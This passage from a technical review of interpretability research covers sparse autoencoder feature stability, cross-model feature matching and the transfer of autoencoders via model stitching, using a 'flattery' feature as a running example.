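Each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other set, a cosine of 0.5. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, the two SAEs have no features in common, yet they cover the same plane. If most activations were pure red, pure green or pure blue, the first dictionary would need fewer active features, and training should favour it. The ambiguity arises when activations are spread around the plane with no preferred directions.

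To check that training behaves like this, the researchers generated artificial activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions lying in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 directions outside the plane almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features also described the unstable features of other SAEs well, so the subspace is reproducible even though the features in it are not. But this subspace is far larger than a plane. The unstable features effectively fill 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Some of the overlap is therefore expected by chance, since a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of the squared length of an average direction.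 Gerasimov and colleagues also accept that basis ambiguity may not explain every unstable feature.

### Dictionary size and canonical units

Even if SAEs trained with different seeds agreed perfectly, a larger dictionary could still produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature breaks down into simpler ones. Agreement between seeds is evidence only about uniqueness. The paper tests completeness and atomicity, mainly on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

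SAE stitching tests whether a smaller SAE's dictionary is complete by inserting features from a larger one. Despite its name, it involves no map between models. When an inserted feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary, the reconstruction usually improved, which means the smaller SAE had missed some information. When the similarity was higher, the reconstruction usually got worse, because the SAE now counted the same information twice.

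To test whether SAE features are atomic, a second SAE was trained on the decoder directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The pressure towards sparsity explains why such compounds form. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. With a dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, a blue square activates two. With a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, it activates only one. The second dictionary gives sparser activations but describes the model less faithfully.

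Every seed might learn the "blue square" feature, so reproducibility alone does not make a feature a real component of the model. Reproducibility is still a minimum requirement. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if separate runs disagree, they can't all be close to the true features. Leask and colleagues doubt that larger SAEs will reach canonical units, and recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A developer comparing two models has to choose a size for each, and a poor pairing could mean comparing an "Einstein" feature in one model with separate "scientist" and "Germany" features in the other.

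### More data and other designs

More training data makes features more reproducible, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. At 25 million, reconstruction was already close to that of the large run, but most features of a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B still differed. By Paulo and Belrose's test, this SAE shared 2% of its features with the large run at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28% to 47% over the same range. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's features have stabilized.

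These figures compare autoencoders trained on different amounts of data rather than from different seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries. That is unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights, so autoencoders trained from different seeds might agree less. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed while increasing the data to as many as ten billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

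The type of SAE makes a larger difference, as their comparison on GPT-2 shows:

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct the activations least accurately. JumpReLU looks like a good compromise. With more features active, a JumpReLU SAE explained 90.2% of the variance and 3.8% of its features were unstable, compared with 11.8% for a TopK SAE with the same explained variance.

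Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the features that reappeared most often, and then briefly training the resulting dictionary. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE, though some features drifted back towards less stable directions during the extra training. Other researchers change how the SAE is trained. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse code for each activation, and reports much better agreement between runs on both language and vision models. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes a penalty on the SAE's weights.

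### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two SAEs may learn features with similar directions, yet editing those features may affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on vision encoders, which turn images into vectors. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from an SAE trained with a different random seed, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the encoder, the layer and the dictionary size, 12%, 41% or 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

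In these three settings, pairs passed only if their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7. Of the pairs above that threshold, 59% to 89% passed, so the usual threshold excludes bad matches but still accepts a fair number of pairs with different effects. A better screen compared what the two features add to the activations on the same images, which accounts for activity as well as direction. It predicted the outcome for about 99% of pairs without running the later layers. Li trained these SAEs on only 4,000 images, and the 12% came from an unusually dense SAE with 552 active features, so the rates for language models could be quite different.

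The connections between features are even harder to reproduce. An attribution graph estimates how a change in each feature at one layer would affect each feature at the next. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026), the same researcher trained SAEs at two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M with six seeds, then tried to reconstruct one seed's graph from another's. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction and 0 no better than an empty graph. Pairing features one to one scored 0.22. Writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other seed scored 0.57, which fits the idea that different runs divide up the same space differently. Only 20% of decoder directions needed just one feature from the other seed.

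TopK causes a further loss. When rebuilding only the part of the graph for features active in the first seed, combinations scored 0.85 if they could use every feature of the second seed, but 0.47 if they could use only its active ones. Most of the loss came from leaving out features that narrowly missed the top k. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. Two runs that shared their starting weights but saw the data in a different order lost nearly as much as runs with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose held the data order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their figures may understate how much two independent runs would disagree.

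### Choosing what to compare

The simplest precaution when comparing two models is to train a second SAE on each and set aside the features that don't reappear. By Gerasimov and colleagues' definitions, one extra run would remove at least 95% of unstable features and at most 5% of stable ones. Features that fall between the two definitions would need more runs. The extra runs also show how often features match between SAEs trained on the same model, which serves as a ceiling for judging the match rate between the two models.

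Besides requiring extra training, this filter would discard a concept that SAEs divide up differently each time, even if both models represent it in the same subspace. For such concepts, a group of features is a better unit than a single feature. A developer with a hundred judgements about flattery could also test the whole procedure directly by retraining the SAE, using the same judgements to choose the flattery feature again, and checking whether turning it down has the same effect.

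These rates may not carry over to the largest models. The largest model in these seed comparisons was Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, while the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 34 million. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, so it could be lower for the Sonnet SAEs.

### Neurons as an alternative

Neurons are part of the model, so everyone who studies it finds the same ones, regardless of an SAE's seed. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish that view, but in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he argued that it was largely a misreading.

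A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that it also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. For neurons whose responses share no single property, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and comes to detect related ones, whereas superposition would group unrelated concepts. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

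According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (2026), Cammarata estimated in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He also went back to GPT-2 XL, where he had interpreted only 1.7% of neurons in 2023. He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026).

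Some readers at OpenAI called the essay historic. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), was enthusiastic but allowed that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about neurons and wrong about what follows. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, did not consider it a significant update and objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Nanda also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture, since neurons may do something quite different in combination. Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The models differ, and so does the standard for counting a neuron as understood. The loose definition matters because a reader who looks hard enough for a common theme will often find one. Scoring the descriptions on new text, with shuffled descriptions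 as a baseline, would be a fairer test.

Other work supports a more modest claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many features of transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate an MLP, are "neurons in disguise". Both results could hold even if some neurons have several meanings.

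If Cammarata is right, using neurons instead of SAE features would avoid the problem of SAE seeds, but a developer would still have to match neurons between models. Separately trained language models have their own seeds, and Chughtai, Chan and Nanda showed in small networks that the details a network learns can vary with its starting point. Cammarata also says that larger models learn narrower neurons, so one neuron in a small model may correspond to several in a large one, as with SAE features. Offshoots would complicate steering too, because turning down a neuron whose main function is flattery would also turn down any other functions that had developed from it. A developer who suspects that an SAE feature is an accident of training can retrain the SAE to find out, but checking a neuron the same way means retraining the language model.

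## Matching features between separately trained autoencoders

Anyone with an SAE for each of two models can look for shared concepts by pairing features that fire on the same text. The text needs no labels, so if the method worked for most features, it would largely satisfy premise 3, which requires finding corresponding features without human judgements.

### From one-layer models to a standard procedure

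The method goes back to Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, who compared two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. For each of 4,096 features in one model's SAE, they found the feature in the other model's SAE whose activations correlated most strongly with it. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way.

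Bricken and colleagues also checked whether matched features have the same effect. In a one-layer model, each feature raises or lowers the probability of every possible next token by a nearly fixed amount, called its logit weight. Some features with similar activity had different logit weights, but the differences were mostly noise. Two features for Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91 in activity but only 0.23 in logit weights. Another pair, which fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, had a correlation of 0.98 in activity and a negative correlation in logit weights. Both "pone" features strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and they differ on tokens that neither model would have predicted anyway. When they counted only a feature's effect on the token that actually followed, Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar activity usually had similar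 effects. This may not hold in deeper models, where later layers can use a feature in different ways.

Later studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the activity of every feature at every token.
2. Correlate each feature of model A with every feature of model B.
3. Give each feature of A the partner with the highest correlation.
4. Drop pairs that look unreliable.
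5. Score the remaining pairs and compare the score with that of random pairings.

With 32,768 features in each SAE, step 2 produces about a billion correlations for each pair of layers. Step 3 assigns a partner to every feature that fires, including those with no real counterpart, so a partner alone is not evidence of a shared concept.

### Transformers and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested whether features still match when the architecture changes. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries a running state from one token to the next instead of using attention. Both models learned from the same text and use the same tokenizer. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of each model. They ran both models on a million tokens and paired each Pythia feature with its best-matching feature from any layer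 of Mamba, keeping every pair. As a baseline, they repeated the search within Pythia.

| Pythia-160M's features compared with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| New SAEs on the same Pythia-160M | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore reduces feature similarity only slightly more than changing the model's seed. Neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba. However, the comparison of features slightly favours Mamba because it has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. Each feature had about 590,000 possible partners in Mamba but only 295,000 in the other Pythia, and a larger pool tends to give a higher best correlation. The SAEs also used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Features from this type of SAE recur most often across seeds, so other types might match less well.

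More than 30% of Pythia's features had a partner with a correlation above 0.95, but most of these fire on a single token, such as a prefix, a digit or a punctuation mark. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity, from single tokens to themes that run through varied contexts, and found that more complex features had lower correlations. Many pairs of complex features had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no discernible meaning.

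Wang and colleagues suggest that two complex features can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples. That is plausible, though a correlation of 0.5 could also come from two different concepts that often appear together. The decline with complexity was weaker between two sets of SAEs on the same model, so at least some of it seems to come from the language models rather than SAE training. A flattery feature would probably be complex.

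None of these comparisons included the random-weights control. Lan and colleagues point out that SAEs trained on random transformers also learn single-token features, so the control would probably reproduce many of the near-perfect matches. The moderate correlations of complex features are therefore more informative about what the models learned than the high correlations of simple ones.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a mechanism that Mamba shares with transformers. When a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, language models tend to predict B. Transformers do this with a pair of attention heads. The researchers replaced parts of Mamba's internal state, watched how the prediction changed, and found the same algorithm, concentrated in layer 17. However, Mamba stores the information about B one token later than a transformer would. If features are shifted in the same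 way, a token-by-token correlation could miss them.

### How matched features are arranged

Lan and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) also tested whether matched features have similar relationships to one another in both models. They paired features by activity, then compared the decoder directions using SVCCA and RSA, the two measures of arrangement described earlier.

One comparison was between Pythia-70m (6 layers) and Pythia-160m (12 layers), and another was between Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Gemma-2-9B (42 layers), which Google released in 2024. Each comparison matched many layers of one model with many layers of the other. The result most relevant to transfer to a larger model comes from layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, both roughly halfway through. SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA was 0.195, against 0.0004. The random scores for the Gemma 2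 models come from only ten shuffles at one pair of layers, but the gap is so large that more shuffles would hardly change the conclusion.

Since only RSA is sensitive to linear stretching, the gap between 0.70 and the RSA score of 0.195 is what one would expect if a linear map could carry much of one arrangement onto the other. The low RSA score is not a serious problem for a developer who plans to learn such a map, but it would be for a method that relied on a feature having the same nearest neighbours in both models.

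Middle layers had the highest similarity scores in both families. In the Pythia models, the most similar block was layers 1 to 3 of the smaller model with layers 4 to 7 of the larger. The first layer never scored significantly better than chance. Wang and colleagues also found that features match best at similar relative depths, but their correlations were highest in the early layers and fell with depth. The two findings are compatible because early layers contain many single-token features, which can fire on the same tokens in both models even if their directions are arranged quite differently.

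### Groups of related features

Lan and colleagues also scored groups of features separately. They had GPT-4 list words for a concept, removed ambiguous ones by hand, and selected feature pairs whose strongest activations were on those words. The table compares layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. Shuffled scores are in brackets.

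| Group | Pythia SVCCA | Pythia RSA | Gemma SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.46 | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.10 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.09 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.10 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.18 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.22 | 0.30 (0.11) |

All of these SVCCA scores except the one for countries in Gemma are significantly higher than the scores for shuffled pairings at the 5% level. They are also higher than the scores for randomly chosen groups of the same size. But the features in those random groups were not well matched, so the difference could partly reflect good matching rather than anything special about emotions or dates. Lan and colleagues propose a stricter comparison with equally large groups of correlated features on mixed topics.

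The features also fit their group names only loosely. The emotions group in Pythia has only 24 pairs, and the most common word among their strongest tokens in the larger model is "free", followed by "pain". A feature that fires on "free" might concern prices or software licences. These results are good evidence that the two models arrange features for particular words in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they share broad concepts such as emotion.

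### What filtering does to the result

The scores above describe only the pairs that passed several filters. Lan and colleagues dropped a pair if one of a feature's five strongest examples fell on punctuation, a space, a line break or padding. They also required the two features to share at least one of their five strongest tokens, and excluded pairs with correlations below 0.1. They removed cases in which several features were matched to the same partner. They report that about 10% to 30% of pairs remained, typically 20%. Their counts for individual pairs of layers range from about 6% to 28%.

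Removing shared partners accounts for much of the loss. Between the two Pythia models, this step discarded 37% to 84% of the pairs that had passed the other filters. Shared partners are common partly because the matching assigns every feature a partner, even when it has no counterpart.

Filtering can change the score substantially. Lan and colleagues tested the punctuation filter on two SAEs trained from different seeds on a one-layer language model trained on children's stories. In this test, the filter covered only full stops and padding.

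| Comparison | Filter | SVCCA before | SVCCA after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two SAEs on one small model | Full stops and padding | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Two SAEs on one small model | Seven random tokens | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-70m layer 2, Pythia-160m layer 3 | Shared partners | 0.03 | 0.35 |

In the second row, discarding features for arbitrary tokens does not raise the score, so the effect is specific to features that fire on full stops and padding. In the third row, the number of pairs falls from 7,788 to 3,152, and the apparent similarity rises from none to moderate.

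Filtering has a good justification. Models gather information about a whole sentence at its punctuation, so one feature may fire on an exclamation mark because the sentence contains a name, while the feature matched to it fires on exclamation marks after sentences about food. Lan and colleagues suggest that such pairs are mistakes, and removing them should raise the score. But the filters also remove features that are inherently hard to match, leaving those most likely to look alike. Random pairings can't correct for this, because they shuffle only the features left after filtering.

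The headline result therefore applies only to features that have an exclusive partner and respond to some of the same words. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, these features are arranged similarly, up to a linear map. They probably make up about a fifth of the dictionary. The other four fifths do not necessarily represent different concepts. When Lan and colleagues compared Gemma-1-2B with its instruction-tuned version, only about half of the pairs were kept, although the two models are nearly the same. For Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, at the layers used in the table of concept groups, 22% were kept. Much of the loss must come from the filters and the SAEs.

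Wang and colleagues' unfiltered average of 0.74 makes it less likely that the similarity between models is just a result of selection. But this average measures the features' activity, not their arrangement, and simple features raise it.

The filters could remove the feature a developer needs for a preference about flattery. A flattery feature might be disqualified because it fires most strongly on the exclamation mark in "What a brilliant question!". Or the small model's feature might respond most to "brilliant" and "genius" and the large model's to "insightful" and "wonderful", so the two would share no top tokens. A developer looking for one known feature should search the unfiltered list and check the best few candidates on new text.

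### Tokenizers, rare features and mismatched SAEs

The need for a shared tokenizer keeps these studies mostly within one model family, apart from Mamba, which uses Pythia's.

Chance matches between rare features are also a problem in samples as small as Lan and colleagues' 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for Gemma. Even a feature that fires six times in 30,000 tokens would probably correlate by chance at about 0.17 with at least one of 32,768 equally rare features, which is above the cut-off of 0.1. In Wang and colleagues' million tokens, the same feature would fire 200 times, and its highest chance correlation would be only about 0.015. Tripling the text to 90,000 tokens left Lan and colleagues' overall scores broadly unchanged, but an individual rare feature could still be matched wrongly.

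Differences between SAEs can also be mistaken for differences between models. Lan and colleagues compared their own SAEs for Pythia-70m, which were trained on 100 million tokens, with EleutherAI's SAEs for the same model, which were trained on 8.2 billion tokens from another dataset. They found almost no similarity at two of the layers. A likely explanation is that features keep changing long after reconstruction has settled, as Ghosh and colleagues found.

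The design of the SAE also matters. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that single-token features are 46 times rarer in LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, than in Gemma Scope at a similar model size. Even on the same model, removing such a feature can destroy the prediction of its token if the feature comes from one family of SAEs, while the model recovers almost at once if it comes from another. When Lan and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B Instruct with its close relative Llama 3.1 8B, they kept only 7% of feature pairs and got an SVCCA score of 0.3. Differences between the two SAEs may explain much of this low match, since they were of different types and one had twice as many features as the other. The comparison also used a late layer, where scores were lower in other models too.

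### Newer models

Lan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared language models from 2024 or earlier, the largest with nine billion parameters. *SharedSAE* applied correlation matching to four newer models of one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. For each matched feature, it took the 50 places in the text where the feature fired most strongly in each model. Two models typically shared 15 of the 50, compared with none expected by chance. With a single dictionary trained on all four models, they typically shared 37.

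Part of that advantage comes from training the shared dictionary to make the models agree. The separate SAEs may also have done worse because they were trained on only 3.9 million text positions, repeated many times, and features are hard to reproduce with so little data. Even so, the gap suggests that separately trained SAEs miss some of what models have in common.

These studies also correlate features on existing web text, a limitation that better matching would not remove. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. Their representations were similar while they processed a problem, but the similarity collapsed when they generated answers. This result concerns whole representations and reasoning, so it may not apply to individual features or to flattery. But flattery appears in a model's replies, so a developer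 should also match features on those, for example by running both models on answers that each has written.

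## Carrying features from a small model to a larger one

Matching features requires an SAE for each model, and chance differences between the two SAEs can cause it to miss concepts that both models have. A developer can avoid this by training one SAE on the small model and converting it into an SAE for the large one. Feature 17 in the small model's dictionary then becomes feature 17 in the large model's, without search or labels. The developer still has to test whether the two features track the same concept.

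In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) carried features from a small model to a larger one using two stitches, one that maps the small model's activations to the large model's and one that maps back.

### Fitting the two maps

Stitching began with image networks. Researchers passed images through the early layers of one network, then a small trained layer, then the later layers of another network. If the combined network worked, they took this as a sign that the two original networks represented images similarly. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) developed the idea into a general tool for vision models.

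A stitch trained on the final task can make two layers look more similar than they are. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined layers from very different depths of small image networks and still got high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch was producing some other representation that happened to give the right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) supports this suspicion by showing that stitches trained on the task often produce activations unlike any the receiving network normally handles. It also shows that when similarity is measured this way, a layer can score as more similar to other layers than to itself.

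Chen and colleagues instead trained their stitches to match activations directly. Their reason was cost, since training on next-token prediction would mean computing gradients through the later layers of both models, but the choice also removes much of the freedom that makes task-trained stitches unreliable. Write x_A and x_B for the two models' activations at the same token. The maps are

up: x_B ≈ W↑x_A + c↑

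down: x_A ≈ W↓x_B + c↓

and training minimises the sum of four squared errors:

1. x_A mapped up, compared with x_B.
2. x_B mapped down, compared with x_A.
3. x_A mapped up and back down, compared with x_A.
4. x_B mapped down and back up, compared with x_B.

Minimizing the last two errors trains each map to undo the other. The fourth error generally can't reach zero, because x_B has more dimensions than x_A and the round trip passes through the smaller space.

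The training text was 180,000 samples of ordinary web text, with special tokens left out. For a given layer of the small model, Chen and colleagues chose the layer of the large model with the highest SVCCA score. However, *Investigating Representation Universality* (2024) stitched Pythia-410m to Pythia-1.4b and could connect the middle of the smaller model to a very early layer of the larger one, so a stitch that preserves predictions doesn't prove that two layers are at the same stage of processing.

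### What gets through a stitch

Chen and colleagues tested the maps by starting to process a text in one model, mapping the activations to the other model, and finishing there. The table gives the next-token loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better.

| Path | Pythia-70m and 160m | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma-2-2B and 9B |
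|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Small, mapped up, finished in large | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Large, mapped down, finished in small | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Small, mapped up and back down | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Large, mapped down and back up | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

When the later layers of GPT-2 medium finish the computation from GPT-2 small's activations, the joined model predicts text as well as GPT-2 small does alone. This is about the best that could be expected, because the upper layers of the larger model can't recover what the smaller one never computed. The other pairs do worse. Gemma-2-2B has a loss of 2.52 by itself and 3.28 when the 9B model finishes its computation, so the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is less than half that of the small model alone. Some of the information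 in the small model's activations is lost in the map, or arrives in a form that the larger model's later layers can't use.

A good round trip, as in the bottom row, is weak evidence that two models share concepts. For every pair, mapping the large model's activations down to the small model's space and back up degrades the large model's performance much less than replacing them with the small model's activations mapped up. The mapped-down activations must therefore contain information from the large model that the small model's own activations lack. A linear map can store such information in directions that the small model barely uses.

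Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, later found the same pattern in the Qwen3 family, using similar maps between Qwen3-1.7B and two larger models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The small model's activations, mapped up, explained 44% of the variance in the 8B model's activations and 50% in the 30B model's. Replacing the linear map with one that included a small neural network raised these figures only to 47% and 51%, so the limit doesn't seem to come from linearity. Mapping the larger models' own activations down and back up preserved 58% and 69% of their variance.

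### Converting the autoencoder

To apply the small model's SAE to the large model, map x_B down, encode it, decode it, and map the result back up. In the notation of the first section, where E and a belong to the encoder and D and b to the decoder, this gives

z = ReLU(E(W↓x_B + c↓ − b) + a)

x̂_B = W↑(Dz + b) + c↑

Every step except ReLU is a matrix multiplication or an addition, so the maps merge into the SAE's own weights:

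z = ReLU(E′x_B + a′) and x̂_B = D′z + b′

with

E′ = EW↓, a′ = a + E(c↓ − b), D′ = W↑D, b′ = W↑b + c↑

The result is an ordinary SAE for the large model, though it was never trained on that model's activations. The derivation also works with TopK or JumpReLU in place of ReLU, because the maps do not act on z.

Suppose the small model has two-dimensional activations and its SAE has a single feature, for flattery, with direction (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same direction and all offsets are zero. The large model has three dimensions. It stores the small model's two coordinates in swapped order at double the size, and it uses its third coordinate for something the small model doesn't represent. The maps are then

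up: (p, q) → (2q, 2p, 0)

down: (r, s, t) → (s/2, r/2)

Multiplying the matrices gives a converted feature that reads along (0.4, 0.3, 0) and writes along (1.6, 1.2, 0). Take the activation x_B = (3.2, 2.4, 3):

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Map down | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Encode | 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2 |
| Decode | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Map up | (3.2, 2.4, 0) |

The converted weights give the same answer in one pass, since 0.4 × 3.2 + 0.3 × 2.4 = 2. The flattery reading is correct, but the third coordinate is missing from the reconstruction. It accounts for 9 of the activation's squared length of 25, so the SAE leaves 36% unexplained. Changing the third coordinate from 3 to 300 would not change any feature's activity. Adding features to the small model's SAE would not help, because every converted feature has zero as the third coordinate of both its reading and writing weights.

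### The rank limit

The same holds for any pair of models in which the second is wider. If the small model's activations have d_A numbers and the large model's have d_B, the down map sends at least d_B − d_A independent directions to zero. The converted SAE can't detect anything along those directions, and it can't write outside a space of d_A dimensions, however many features it has. For Gemma-2-2B and 9B, it misses at least 1,280 dimensions.

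Chen and colleagues measured how well the converted SAEs work without further training. "Added loss" is the increase in next-token loss when the model runs on the SAE's reconstructions.

| Pair | Unexplained variance, small model | Unexplained variance, large model | Added loss, small model | Added loss, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
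| Gemma-2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

For Gemma, the share of variance that the SAE fails to explain doubles from 0.21 to 0.42. Chen and colleagues partly attribute this to the rank limit, but the limit may explain fairly little of the damage, at least for GPT-2. The round trip through the maps has the same rank limit and raised GPT-2 medium's loss by only 0.04, while the converted SAE raised it by 0.96. Most of the damage must come from putting the small model's dictionary in the middle of that trip. The mapped-down activation still contains much of what the large model added, but an SAE trained on the small model has no features for it and discards it.

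Equal width doesn't solve the problem either. Qwen3-1.7B and the 30B model in Vitenko's study both have activations of 2,048 numbers, yet the round trip between them lost 31% of the variance.

A concept that only the large model has can also cause false readings. In the worked example, it lay entirely along the third coordinate, which doesn't affect the converted SAE's readings. With many concepts in superposition, its direction would more likely be something like (0.6, 0, 0.8). Five units of it would then add (3, 0, 4) to the activation and raise the flattery reading by 1.2, even with no flattery present. The down map can learn to cancel this effect if the concept is common in the text used to fit the maps, but is less likely to if the concept is rare and so contributes little to the fitting error.

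### Using the converted autoencoder as a starting point

Further training on the large model's activations removes the rank limit, because it can move features in any direction. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-160m from converted weights and from random ones. The SAEs that started from converted weights needed 30% to 50% less compute to explain around 90% of the variance, counting the compute used for the stitch. They repeated the experiment on GPT-2.

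The compute saving depends on already having the small model's SAE. By their estimates, fully training the SAE on Pythia-160m takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, the stitch takes about 1% of that, and training the SAE on Pythia-70m takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶. Halving the Pythia-160m run saves 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is less than the Pythia-70m SAE requires. The method is therefore useful for someone who wants SAEs for both models, or who plans to convert one SAE for several larger models. For small dictionaries, the stitch alone uses more compute than it saves. The advantage may also shrink in longer runs, since the fitted curves of error against compute are flatter when training starts from the converted SAE than from a random initialization.

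For transferring preferences, the correspondence between features is more useful than the saved compute. The features' directions moved less during training when they started from converted values than from random ones, so many features probably still represent the same concepts. But SAEs that start from the same weights tend to agree more than others, and a feature may keep its index while drifting to a neighbouring concept. Comparing its activity in the two models before and after training would show whether it has drifted. *SharedSAE* avoids this drift by freezing a dictionary and training only a new model's encoder, decoder and biases around it.

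### Which features transfer well

A developer can't tell from an average over the dictionary whether the flattery feature survives. Chen and colleagues scored each feature separately. Like Bricken and colleagues, they multiplied the feature's activity at each token by its direct effect on the score of the token that came next, then correlated these products between the small model's feature and its converted version. This tests activity and effect together but ignores effects that pass through later layers.

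To separate features for grammar from features for meaning, a language model rewrote each sentence five times, keeping the structure and replacing the content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature that fires on the original and all five rewrites, like one for the last comma in a list, counts as structural. A feature that fires on only some of them, like one for food, counts as semantic. The sorting is rough, since a feature for the word "But" counts as structural whenever the rewrites keep that word.

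Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features transferred either very well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that structural features fire more often and so account for more of the variance that the maps learn to preserve. They also suggest that larger models may use much of their extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings. A flattery feature would probably count as semantic, so its transfer is hard to predict.

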